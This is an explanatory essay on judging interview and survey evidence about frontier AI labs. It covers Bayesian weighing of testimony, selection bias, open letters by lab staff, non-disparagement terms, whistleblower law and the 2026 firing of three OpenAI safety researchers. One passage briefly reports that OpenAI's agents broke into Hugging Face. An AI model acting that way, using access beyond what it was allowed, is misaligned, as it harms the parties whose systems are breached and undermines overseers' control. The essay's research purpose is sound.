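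Specific detail adds weight when a false account would be unlikely to contain it. For example, "the head of testing sent a two-page memo to four people on the Tuesday before launch" can carry more weight than "the safety team objected". Many honest witnesses would not remember that much, so the probability of hearing the longer version might be only 0.3 if the claim is true. But a liar would risk being contradicted by the people she named, and someone who was merely confused would probably be vaguer. If the probability of hearing the longer version is 0.02 when the claim is false, it is 15 times as likely when the claim is true, and hearing it raises a belief of 0.3 to 0.87.

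Detail adds little to an account's credibility if the speaker could have read it in a newspaper or if nobody could check it. A liar could easily invent a vivid description of the chief executive's expression. A detail such as a memo sent to four people is more useful, because an interviewer can ask the recipients about it. Their answers are further evidence and may count for more than the original account.

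Agreement between people with opposed interests is strong evidence because no single motive explains it. The aggrieved witness's account has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the executive's admission has a ratio of 20. If neither got the story from the other, their accounts together raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.93. Two witnesses with the same grievance would raise it only to 0.49, even if they had never spoken to each other, and it would take nine such witnesses to raise it above 0.93.

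However, the witness and the executive corroborate each other only on the claims they both make. If the witness says that the lab ignored an objection and the executive says that the team "raised some points, which we dealt with", they agree that the team raised something before launch, but not that it still objected on launch day.

### Are the probabilities just made up?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows whether a witness would lie one time in ten or four times in ten. Fairfield and Charman accept much of this criticism. They say that researchers have no clear procedure for turning interviews into exact probabilities, and that using numbers can give vague judgements "false precision". They also found the method laborious. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform weighs six pieces of evidence under four explanations and is longer than the original article, which also covered three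 other cases.

Checkel (2024), in *Process Analytics in Political Science*, agrees that Bayesian reasoning has made process tracing more rigorous, but he objects to attaching numbers to prior beliefs and pieces of evidence, which he thinks breaks a continuous process into snapshots. He also complains that process tracers pay too little attention to how they collect data, including how they conduct interviews. This is a serious problem for research on labs, because careful calculation cannot make up for an interviewer's failure to ask a witness how she knew what she reported.

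Humphreys and Jacobs let researchers use a range of values, instead of a single number, for how likely a piece of evidence is under each explanation, and include that uncertainty in the calculation. Fairfield and Charman answer that this only moves the guesswork to the choice of range, and that within a single case only the average of the range matters. If a researcher can't tell whether the witness is aggrieved and thinks the chances are even, the probability of a false report is midway between 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.25, and the witness's account raises the belief to 0.51. That is a fair summary of the researcher's doubt, but it depends on a guess about how likely a grievance is.

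A sensitivity check is more helpful. The researcher repeats the calculation with different numbers to see whether the conclusion changes. The table shows this check for one account, keeping the probability of a true report at 0.6.

| Prior | Belief if false reports have probability 0.05 | If 0.1 | If 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

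The results range from 0.14 to 0.92, so reasonable people can still disagree widely after a single account. In the Chilean case, by contrast, Fairfield and Charman conclude that a sceptic would need an extremely strong prior against their explanation to remain unconvinced, or would have to think the evidence far weaker than they do. Researchers can also publish only the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors.

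The numbers are still invented despite these replies, and nobody should quote 0.72 as though someone had measured it. But they help people see what they disagree about, and Fairfield and Charman expect them to be most useful for that and for training researchers' judgement. If a lab's critic puts the chance of a false report at 0.05 and its defender puts it at 0.4, they disagree about the witness's motives and can look for evidence about those. The rules that matter most in practice hardly depend on the numbers. A repeated story adds no evidence, whatever the prior, and an account that people would give whether or not it was true is weak evidence however many of them give it.

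### Explanations nobody thought of

The calculation also needs the probability of hearing the account if the claim is false, and a claim can be false in many ways. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is weak evidence of the suspect's guilt if the only other possible killer is the suspect's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other possibility is a stranger. Fairfield and Charman therefore tell researchers to name the rival explanations and judge the evidence under each one.

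How much an account should change a belief depends on which explanations are being compared. In the Chilean interviews, members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered ending the tax break in several earlier reforms but dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judge this testimony 1,000 times as likely under their own explanation as under the theory that Chile's institutions encourage parties to cooperate, since the institutions had not changed. They judge it only twice as likely under their explanation as under the theory that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

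*Bayesian Answers* takes a more relaxed view, arguing that a murder trial needs only two hypotheses, guilty and not guilty, because together they cover every possibility. Considering who else might have done it can help but is not logically necessary.

The worked example shows why naming the rival possibilities is safer. Suppose the 0.70 probability that the claim is false covers two possibilities: the safety team never objected in writing, or it did but withdrew the objection before release. A witness who had heard of the objection but not the withdrawal would honestly report that the lab overruled the team. The numbers in the table are again invented.

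| Explanation | Prior | Probability that a witness reports an overruled objection | Belief after one account | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab overruled a written objection | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| The team withdrew its objection | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| The team never objected in writing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Below 0.01 |

After one account the probability is 0.72, as before, because the two ways of being wrong average out to the original 0.1. After two accounts it is 0.86, lower than the 0.94 that comes from treating every false possibility as one. This is because both witnesses could have missed the withdrawal, even though they have not spoken to each other. Going by the table, a third person who had heard of the objection would add less than someone who knew whether it still stood on launch day.

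A researcher who names rival explanations may still miss one that nobody has thought of. Fairfield and Charman recommend adding the new explanation when it turns up and redoing the calculation, which is sensible but doesn't help before then. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, questions whether the method lets researchers engage fully with rival explanations, and concludes that it currently introduces more bias than it corrects. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply in the same journal, defends the method and tries to clarify how researchers should compare more than two explanations and what it means for them to be mutually exclusive.

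The defence is most convincing for narrow factual claims. A safety team can do only a limited number of things with a written objection, and someone who knows how the lab works could probably list them. The defence is much less convincing for motives, because they can overlap. An executive may have kept a launch date because of a competitor, a promise to customers, or both. Fairfield and Charman suggest dividing such overlapping explanations into separate hypotheses, such as "mostly the competitor" and "both about equally". The researcher would then have to judge how much more likely the executive would be to mention the competitor if it had been her main reason than if both reasons had mattered about equally.

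## Who agrees to be interviewed

Most people whom researchers contact about frontier labs decline or never reply. If those who agree to be interviewed differ from those who don't in ways that bear on the question, the interviews can mislead even when the researcher weighs each account carefully. This error, called selection bias, can make a rare complaint look common or hide a common one.

### Twenty-five interviews from 182 invitations

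For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them, or 14 percent, in August and September 2025. They asked whether AI systems would come to do AI research themselves, and whether this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

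Seven participants had written papers found in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement". Eight were recruited through workshops at machine-learning conferences. The other ten were recruited through snowball sampling and professional contacts, some of them made at a programme that trains people for AI safety research. People recruited this way may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. But the literature search also included critics of the idea, and the interviewers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. It is unclear whether the recruitment biased the sample, or in which direction.

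Of the 25 researchers, 20 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews were about that subject and included a question on how it compared with other AI risks, so the figure does not show how many would have raised it unprompted.

Field and colleagues also report a divide between labs and universities. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path from current systems to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the participants at frontier labs said their colleagues discussed the subject regularly. A PhD student said that raising it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some lab participants said selection partly explained the divide, because "deep believers" often leave universities to join labs. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors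 and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

The divide rests on seven people at labs and nine at universities, though it may well be real. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, whereas all seven lab participants were research scientists, so experience could account for some of the difference. Recruitment could too, but the study's participant list gives each person's role and type of employer, not how the interviewers found them. If most of the lab researchers came through safety networks and most of the academics through workshops on coding, the two groups might disagree even if labs and universities as a whole did not.

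### What the other 157 might have said

If none of the 157 researchers who did not take part would have put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, 20 of all 182 would hold that view, or 11 percent. If all of them would have, the total would be 177, or 97 percent. These figures are worst-case bounds, a method that the economist Charles Manski did much to develop. They are far apart because the method makes no assumptions about what the missing researchers think.

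Narrowing the range requires an assumption. If the researchers who did not take part were at least half as likely as the participants to share the worry, the lower bound would rise to 45 percent, but the extra 34 points would rest on a guess about people whom nobody interviewed. Even the wide bounds apply only to the 182 people invited, who were not a random sample of AI researchers. Field and colleagues accept this and make no claim about a consensus in the field.

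The interviews still show that this worry is not limited to outsiders. At least 20 of the 25 interviewees shared it in 2025. Only 14 of the 25 had never been lab researchers, so at least six of those 20 were current or former lab researchers.

The interviews also recorded people's reasons, which a reader can judge without knowing how many others share them. One lab researcher called self-improving AI a "superset worry" because it would improve every other capability as well. Field and colleagues found a similar idea in 18 of the transcripts, but that number doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

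### Six people out of eight

Suppose eight people took part in a decision to release a model. A researcher interviews six of them, and five say that the company overruled its safety staff. Depending on what the other two would say, between five and seven of the eight would give that account, which is a majority in every case.

A researcher learns more about the group of eight from those six interviews than about the group of 182 from 25 interviews, because the gap between the lowest and highest possible share always equals the share of people the researcher did not reach. Only the third row of the table comes from a real study.

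| Interviewed or surveyed | Group the claim is about | Answered yes | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 25 | 30 | 20 | 67% | 83% |
| 25 | 182 | 20 | 11% | 97% |
| 1,500 | 15,000 | 1,200 | 8% | 98% |

The second and third rows have the same number of interviews and the same answers, but the range is much narrower in the second because the researcher reached 25 of the 30 people. For the same reason, a study of one decision can be convincing with half a dozen interviews, while a survey of a whole company can get a thousand replies and still not answer its main question.

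Good coverage depends on an accurate list of who took part in the decision. If two advisers also took part and none of the six interviewees mentioned them, the group has ten members and the bounds become five to nine out of ten. Interviewees may forget a colleague who joined by phone or leave out someone they dislike. A researcher should check the list against a second source, such as the meeting invitation or the names on an approval form.

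Who declined also matters. If the two who declined were the executive who made the final choice and the head of the safety team, the researcher would have six accounts of a conversation between two other people. The five who say that safety staff were overruled might all have missed a message in which the head of safety withdrew her objection. Readers learn far more from "six of eight, without the executive or the head of safety" than from "six interviews", and a researcher can usually report this without naming anyone.

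### The case against random sampling

Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argues that random selection, the usual remedy for selection bias, is the wrong way to choose interviewees when reconstructing an event. Like Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo, he recommends that process tracers identify the people most involved and approach them directly, since the aim is not to generalise about a wider population.

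A simple calculation supports him. If eight of a lab's 3,000 employees took part in a decision, a researcher who interviews 100 employees chosen at random has a 76 percent chance of missing all eight.

Tansey's argument is about whom to approach, but the people approached still decide whether to talk, and their decision may depend on the thing the researcher wants to know. Suppose a researcher contacts 20 people who worked on a launch, five of whom believe that the lab overruled its safety staff. Four of those five are upset enough to talk, but only three of the other 15 see a reason to. The researcher hears the complaint in four of seven interviews, though only a quarter of the people contacted believe it.

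Some projects draw mainly on people who are already worried. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that Gladstone, a private company, wrote for the US government, which included concerns that lab employees had shared in private. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, who co-wrote the report, told TIME that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe. Such a project can collect valuable warnings, but its contributors are worried almost by definition, so their agreement doesn't show how many of their colleagues are worried.

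The same caution applies to larger numbers of sources. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources for the view that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. With that many sources, the story is unlikely to rest on one or two disgruntled people. But to estimate what share of staff held this view, a reader would need to know how many people Mills approached and what the rest of them thought.

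Differences in who agrees to talk distort the findings less when the question is whether something happened. If one of the four upset employees has the memo in which the safety team objected, the memo is evidence even if she was keener to talk than her colleagues. But someone who refused an interview may know that the memo was a draft that nobody sent. Tansey's method works best when the researcher keeps pursuing the people most likely to contradict the story and asks those who do talk what the others would say.

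### When random selection helps

Random selection is more useful when researchers know who belongs to a group and want to hear the range of views in it. Mohammadi, König and Zimmermann (2025), in *Multi-layered sampling strategy for qualitative interviews*, warn that snowball sampling can leave out whole points of view. They also note that researchers often resort to it because experts are hard to reach, even when their identities are known.

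Mohammadi and colleagues wanted to interview academics who had judged grant applications for the European Research Council. The council publishes the names of its panel members each year, so they could compile a list of 1,241 people who had served between 2010 and 2020 in the social sciences and humanities. They divided the list into subgroups by features such as panel, role and how often each person had served, then drew at random from each subgroup in proportion to its size. This gave them 72 candidates. After checking that the selection also varied in other respects, such as gender, they planned 24 interviews from it.

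Outsiders have no full list of the people behind a lab's safety decisions, but they can sometimes compile a partial one. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for instance, names more than 200 people as authors. A researcher studying how the people building a model saw its testing could sort such a list by team and sample from each team.

Even a random sample can miss a view by chance. If 10 percent of a large workforce thinks that a test was rigged, the chance that none of 12 randomly chosen people thinks so is 0.9 to the 12th power, or 28 percent. Work, Groves and colleagues, and the researchers who studied representational harms all interviewed 12 people, so each study would have run that risk even with a perfectly random sample. It takes 29 people to bring the risk below 5 percent.

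Self-selection can raise or lower these odds. If people who think the test was rigged are half as likely as others to accept an interview, the chance that 12 interviews include none of them rises to 52 percent. If they are twice as likely to accept, it falls to 9 percent. Volunteers are therefore sometimes a better sample for discovering that a complaint exists, though a worse one for estimating how common it is.

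### How 1,500 answers can be worth 44

It is natural to think that a large enough survey would overcome these problems. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018) why it may not when people choose for themselves whether to answer. He begins with an equation that holds for any sample:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the difference between the sample's average answer and the whole population's. The share of the population that answered is f, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. The term ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and giving a particular answer. It is zero if people on both sides of a question are equally likely to reply.

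Suppose frontier labs have 15,000 staff, half of whom think their company releases models too quickly. A survey goes to all of them and 1,500 reply, so f is 0.1 and the square root of (1 − f)/f is 3. Because staff are evenly divided on this yes-or-no question, σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5, or 0.075. In the survey, 57.5 percent of respondents will say releases are too quick, compared with 50 percent of all staff who think so.

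A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, and in practice nobody would notice it. It arises here if 11.5 percent of the people who think releases are too quick reply to the survey, compared with 8.5 percent of everyone else. Yet a random sample of only 44 people would typically be wrong by about the same 7.5 points. Meng's formula for the size of the equivalent random sample gives this result directly:

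equivalent random sample = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ² = (0.1 / 0.9) × (1 / 0.0025) ≈ 44

Reporting the usual margin of error would mislead readers further. For 1,500 random answers, the margin is about 2.5 points either way, so the survey's organisers might announce that between 55 and 60 percent of staff think releases are too quick. They would be wrong, and readers would be more inclined to believe them because the survey was large.

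Meng's best-known example is the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it in a survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or about 1 percent of eligible voters, would be roughly as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

Nobody can calculate ρ for a new survey without knowing what the people who ignored it would have said. In the survey of lab staff, a correlation of 0.01 would make the 1,500 replies worth about 1,100 random ones, and a correlation of 0.1 would make them worth 11. The number 44 is therefore only an illustration, but researchers still have good reason to follow up with people who have not replied. If they picked 100 employees at random and persuaded all of them to answer, they would do better than with the 1,500 volunteers in the example.

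### What the signatures on a letter show

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included senior executives such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

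The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signers on the first day. That evening, a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, with 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Anthropic employees accounted for 533 of the signatures, OpenAI employees for 330, Google employees for 191 and Meta employees for 62. The total kept growing, and the software developer Simon Willison later quoted 1,324.

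The letter shows that at least 867 people supported its request under their own names or, in a few cases, names they use online. Anyone can check many of those names against public profiles. Including the anonymous signers raises the minimum to 1,134, provided that the organisers verified that they were employees. The letter does not show how many others supported the request, because people who did not sign may have disagreed with it, disliked the wording, been on holiday or never heard of it.

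*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of staff who signed, based on LinkedIn's employee counts. He arrived at 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and its AI division, Google DeepMind. The last figure is shaky because Trask divided by 10,219 employees, which seems to be the size of DeepMind alone, but the signers from Google include people in hardware and cloud computing. The true minimum for DeepMind is probably lower.

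Anthropic's share is three times OpenAI's, but support may not have been three times as common there. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which may have made signing feel safe or even expected. The organisers may also have had more friends at Anthropic. According to thezvi, the organisers seem to have focused on senior people, who signed at a far higher rate.

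A signature is also weak evidence of what a person thinks beyond the request itself. As thezvi explains, the wording allowed people to sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another signer from OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping". A researcher could not conclude from their signatures that both believed their employer was reckless. The letter is even weaker evidence about particular decisions, since it mentions none.

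Almost a quarter of the people who signed the letter on the first day withheld their names, even though some of the most senior people in the industry had signed it. If people hesitate to put their names to a request that their own bosses support, they may be much more reluctant to criticise those bosses in an interview. Some of the anonymous signers, though, may only have wanted to avoid abuse online.

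### Anonymous surveys

An anonymous survey could reach people who would never agree to an interview. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for employees who raise concerns about AI, designed one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies deal with concerns. The core part takes five minutes and a longer part takes ten more. Every question is optional, including the one about the person's employer.

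AIWI tells respondents that it will not compare or rank companies, so their answers can't make their employer look better or worse. That may remove one motive for slanting an answer. It also means the survey probably won't reveal much about any one lab. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

Anonymity makes it hard to tell who is answering. AIWI plans to distribute the survey through "verified entry points", include trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer, and remove responses that contradict themselves. It also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, although elsewhere it promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean only that it collects nothing that could identify anyone, but a nervous employee who notices the discrepancy could easily decide not to take part.

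None of these checks is conclusive. A former employee or a well-informed friend might pass a quiz about life at a lab, and a new recruit might fail it. How much impostors distort the results depends on how common the reported experience is. Suppose 200 real employees and ten impostors reply, and all ten impostors claim to have seen a manager suppress a safety report. If 30 percent of the real employees have seen this, the survey result will be 33 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 2 percent have, the result will be 7 percent, more than three times the true rate. An anonymous survey is therefore better at measuring common experiences, such as not knowing where to report a concern, than at establishing that something rare and serious happened.

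A researcher can reduce the problem by checking each person's identity in private and then withholding it, as journalists do. But this works only with people who trust the researcher, so those who trust nobody will still be missing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* recommends that whistleblower programmes accept anonymous reports, even though few of the whistleblowers in its cases reported anonymously. Their small number doesn't undermine the recommendation, because all 30 cases involve people who came forward, so they can't show how many others kept quiet for lack of an anonymous way to speak.

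### Leavers, stayers, safety staff and product staff

Former and current employees both have reasons to exaggerate a lab's failings and reasons to understate them. The table lists some likely ones. People often assume that former employees exaggerate failings and current employees hide them, and either may be true in a given case. Contracts and fear of dismissal also keep some people silent.

| Group | Why they might make the lab look worse | Why they might make it look better | What they may not know |
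|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers | A grievance, a job at a rival, or a wish to justify leaving | Shares in the lab, friends who work there, or hope of returning | Anything that changed after they left |
| Stayers | Hope that outside pressure will win an argument they are losing inside | Loyalty, ambition, or the departure of colleagues who disagreed most | What managers discussed with people who have since gone |
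| Safety staff | Daily contact with problems, or a case to make for more resources | Pride in tests they designed and approved | The commercial reasons for a launch date |
| Product staff | Anger at a rushed launch, or a wish to blame the reviewers for a fault | Pride in the product, or a belief that objections were routine | Warnings that never left the safety team |

The launch of GPT-4o shows how misleading the stereotypes can be. The representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, a member of safety staff, defended the tests that other people familiar with the launch had criticised. He may have been right, but he was also defending his own team's work. A researcher who expected every safety employee to be a critic might have overlooked that.

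Employees who quit a lab may also share many views with those who stay. Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 as an Anthropic employee, then quit publicly in September, warning that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that one of his former colleagues wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." If that is right, Coxon differed from many of those who stayed mainly in what he was willing to say in public. But "all" may mean only the people in that chat, and employees who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to join it or to describe it to a reporter.

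In the same article, which draws on a dozen employees at several companies, six people said that some AI workers were urging senior executives to pause development. These workers had stayed but may have been as worried as anyone who left. Some people stay at a lab because they trust it and others because they think they can do more good inside than out, so a researcher who asks only whether someone still works there can't distinguish the two groups.

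A researcher can partly test for these biases by asking people from each group a question that a dated record can settle, such as how many days the testers had. If the log shows seven days, but leavers remember four on average and stayers remember ten, the researcher knows how far off each group is. This check is limited because people who are accurate about dates may still be unfair about motives. The researcher can also compare people who agreed to talk immediately with those who agreed only after several requests. If the reluctant ones tell a different story, those who never agreed might differ even more.

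Agreement between people with opposed interests is strong evidence, so the most useful comparison is between members of different groups who attended the same meeting. If a safety researcher who left the lab remembers someone asking for another week of tests and a product manager who stayed does not, the next person to approach is someone else who attended and belongs to neither team.

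## What current and former staff are free to say

Current and former staff at frontier labs may have signed contracts that forbid them from discussing decisions they took part in, even if they want to. Current staff also risk their jobs by talking. An interviewer who doesn't know about these constraints can easily mistake a person's silence for having nothing to report.

### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and equity

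A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement, forbids a person to reveal the company's secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals no secrets. An employee who has signed only the first can say "I thought the launch was reckless", but can't describe the unpublished test results that led her to think so. If she has signed both, she can't safely criticise the launch even if she relies only on a newspaper report.

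Confidentiality agreements remove detail from favourable and unfavourable accounts alike, unless the company lets some people speak. Non-disparagement agreements block only criticism, so interviews with people who signed them make the company look better than it is.

Labs pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights, which usually "vests" (is earned) in stages over several years. Suppose an engineer has vested shares worth $1 million and will earn another $600,000 if she stays two more years. If the lab fires her for giving an interview, she loses the $600,000. If she resigns, she also loses the $600,000 but would normally keep the $1 million. But if her exit contract lets the lab cancel her vested shares when she criticises it, she has $1 million at stake for as long as the contract lasts.

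### OpenAI's exit terms

News reports in May 2024 revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that the terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising OpenAI, even using public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). It is strong evidence that he was sincere, because silence would have protected the money, but much weaker evidence that he was right. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around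 the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That is a prediction about the company, so other interviewees could not confirm it the way they could confirm an account of a meeting.

OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. As Bullock and Arnold point out, the promise did not change the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose them, so another lab could still try something similar. Researchers reading interviews from before May 2024 should also consider that former OpenAI staff who said nothing critical may have been content or may have signed the terms.

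In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws dealt with illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered such risks and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Seven signers gave their names. The six anonymous signers included all four who still worked at OpenAI, so a researcher could not have found a current OpenAI employee to interview from the published names.

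### What the law protects in late 2026

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report certain problems to certain recipients. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives its broadest protection to a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The next section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, bars frontier developers from punishing these employees for certain disclosures or using a contract to prevent them. It covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

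California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees are protected only when they report violations of the law, and that it is unclear exactly who counts as covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the covered group.

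Article 87 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*) applies the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to breaches of the Act. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, whistleblower protection explicitly covers such breaches from August 2, 2026. The protection extends to employees, former workers, contractors, suppliers and job applicants. They can report within their organisation or to the authorities, and can go public in certain situations, such as when there is an urgent public interest or a risk of retaliation.

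The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, who sponsored the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in Congress on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses takes over in January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If the bill has not passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

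| Law | Status | Who has protection | What they can report | Permitted recipients | Does it cover a researcher or journalist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Covered employees; other employees for violations only | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | No |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblowing Directive | In force | Employees, former workers, contractors, suppliers, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The organisation, the authorities, sometimes the public | A journalist sometimes; a confidential research interview probably not |
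| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company | No |

SB 53 protects a tester in California who tells the attorney general that her lab hid a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't protect her if she tells a university researcher the same thing. In Europe, giving a story to a newspaper could count as public disclosure if the legal conditions are met. A confidential interview that a researcher summarises two years later is less likely to count, because it doesn't make the breach public when the employee reports it.

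Bullock and Arnold accept that the federal bill would not cover disclosures to the media and watchdog groups. They favour limiting recipients so that disgruntled employees can't hand technical secrets to competitors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to protect public disclosure where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where a serious danger is imminent. They also point out that the bill omits people at partner organisations who test a lab's models, although these testers may see that a lab has misreported its results. Gitau's co-authors, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, also wrote the article about Kokotajlo, and Koch founded AIWI, the nonprofit behind the anonymous staff survey.

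Protected reports may not reach outsiders either. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, according to the bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley. But a company's officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries of disclosures, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Those summaries may be useful contemporaneous records if a court orders a lab to produce them.

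None of this makes it illegal to give an interview. Staff can discuss public information, and they can share their opinions if they haven't agreed to non-disparagement terms. An interviewer can ask "Did you have enough time to do the tests properly?" without asking for a test score, though the answer will be harder to check than a score.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1, 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Balesni had argued that labs should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier".

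The Wall Street Journal published a detailed account, which the Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1 a news site reported design details of OpenAI's newest model, Astra, and OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

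OpenAI said in a statement on October 9 that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what they had described in an open letter the day before, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not publicly identified the sensitive information involved.

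The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the news site. Korbak says OpenAI gave him a reason only verbally and did not specify what he had said to METR or when. Balesni, who called the firings "pretextual", says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI cited repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately.

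Balesni has since said he partly wishes it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If it was, OpenAI's managers might sincerely but mistakenly believe that the three broke the rules.

### Why outsiders cannot yet decide

Most of the public statements would be much the same whichever account is true. OpenAI would deny punishing dissent either way. The researchers could sincerely believe that OpenAI fired them for their safety work even if its investigators cared only about the leak. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter, but, as thezvi observes, it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

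The choice of people also doesn't show whether the leak investigation was honest or a pretext. All three had expressed alarm about AI in public, which fits a pretext. But an honest investigation could have led to the same people, because it would naturally start with staff who talk to outside researchers, and at OpenAI those included safety staff whose job required it.

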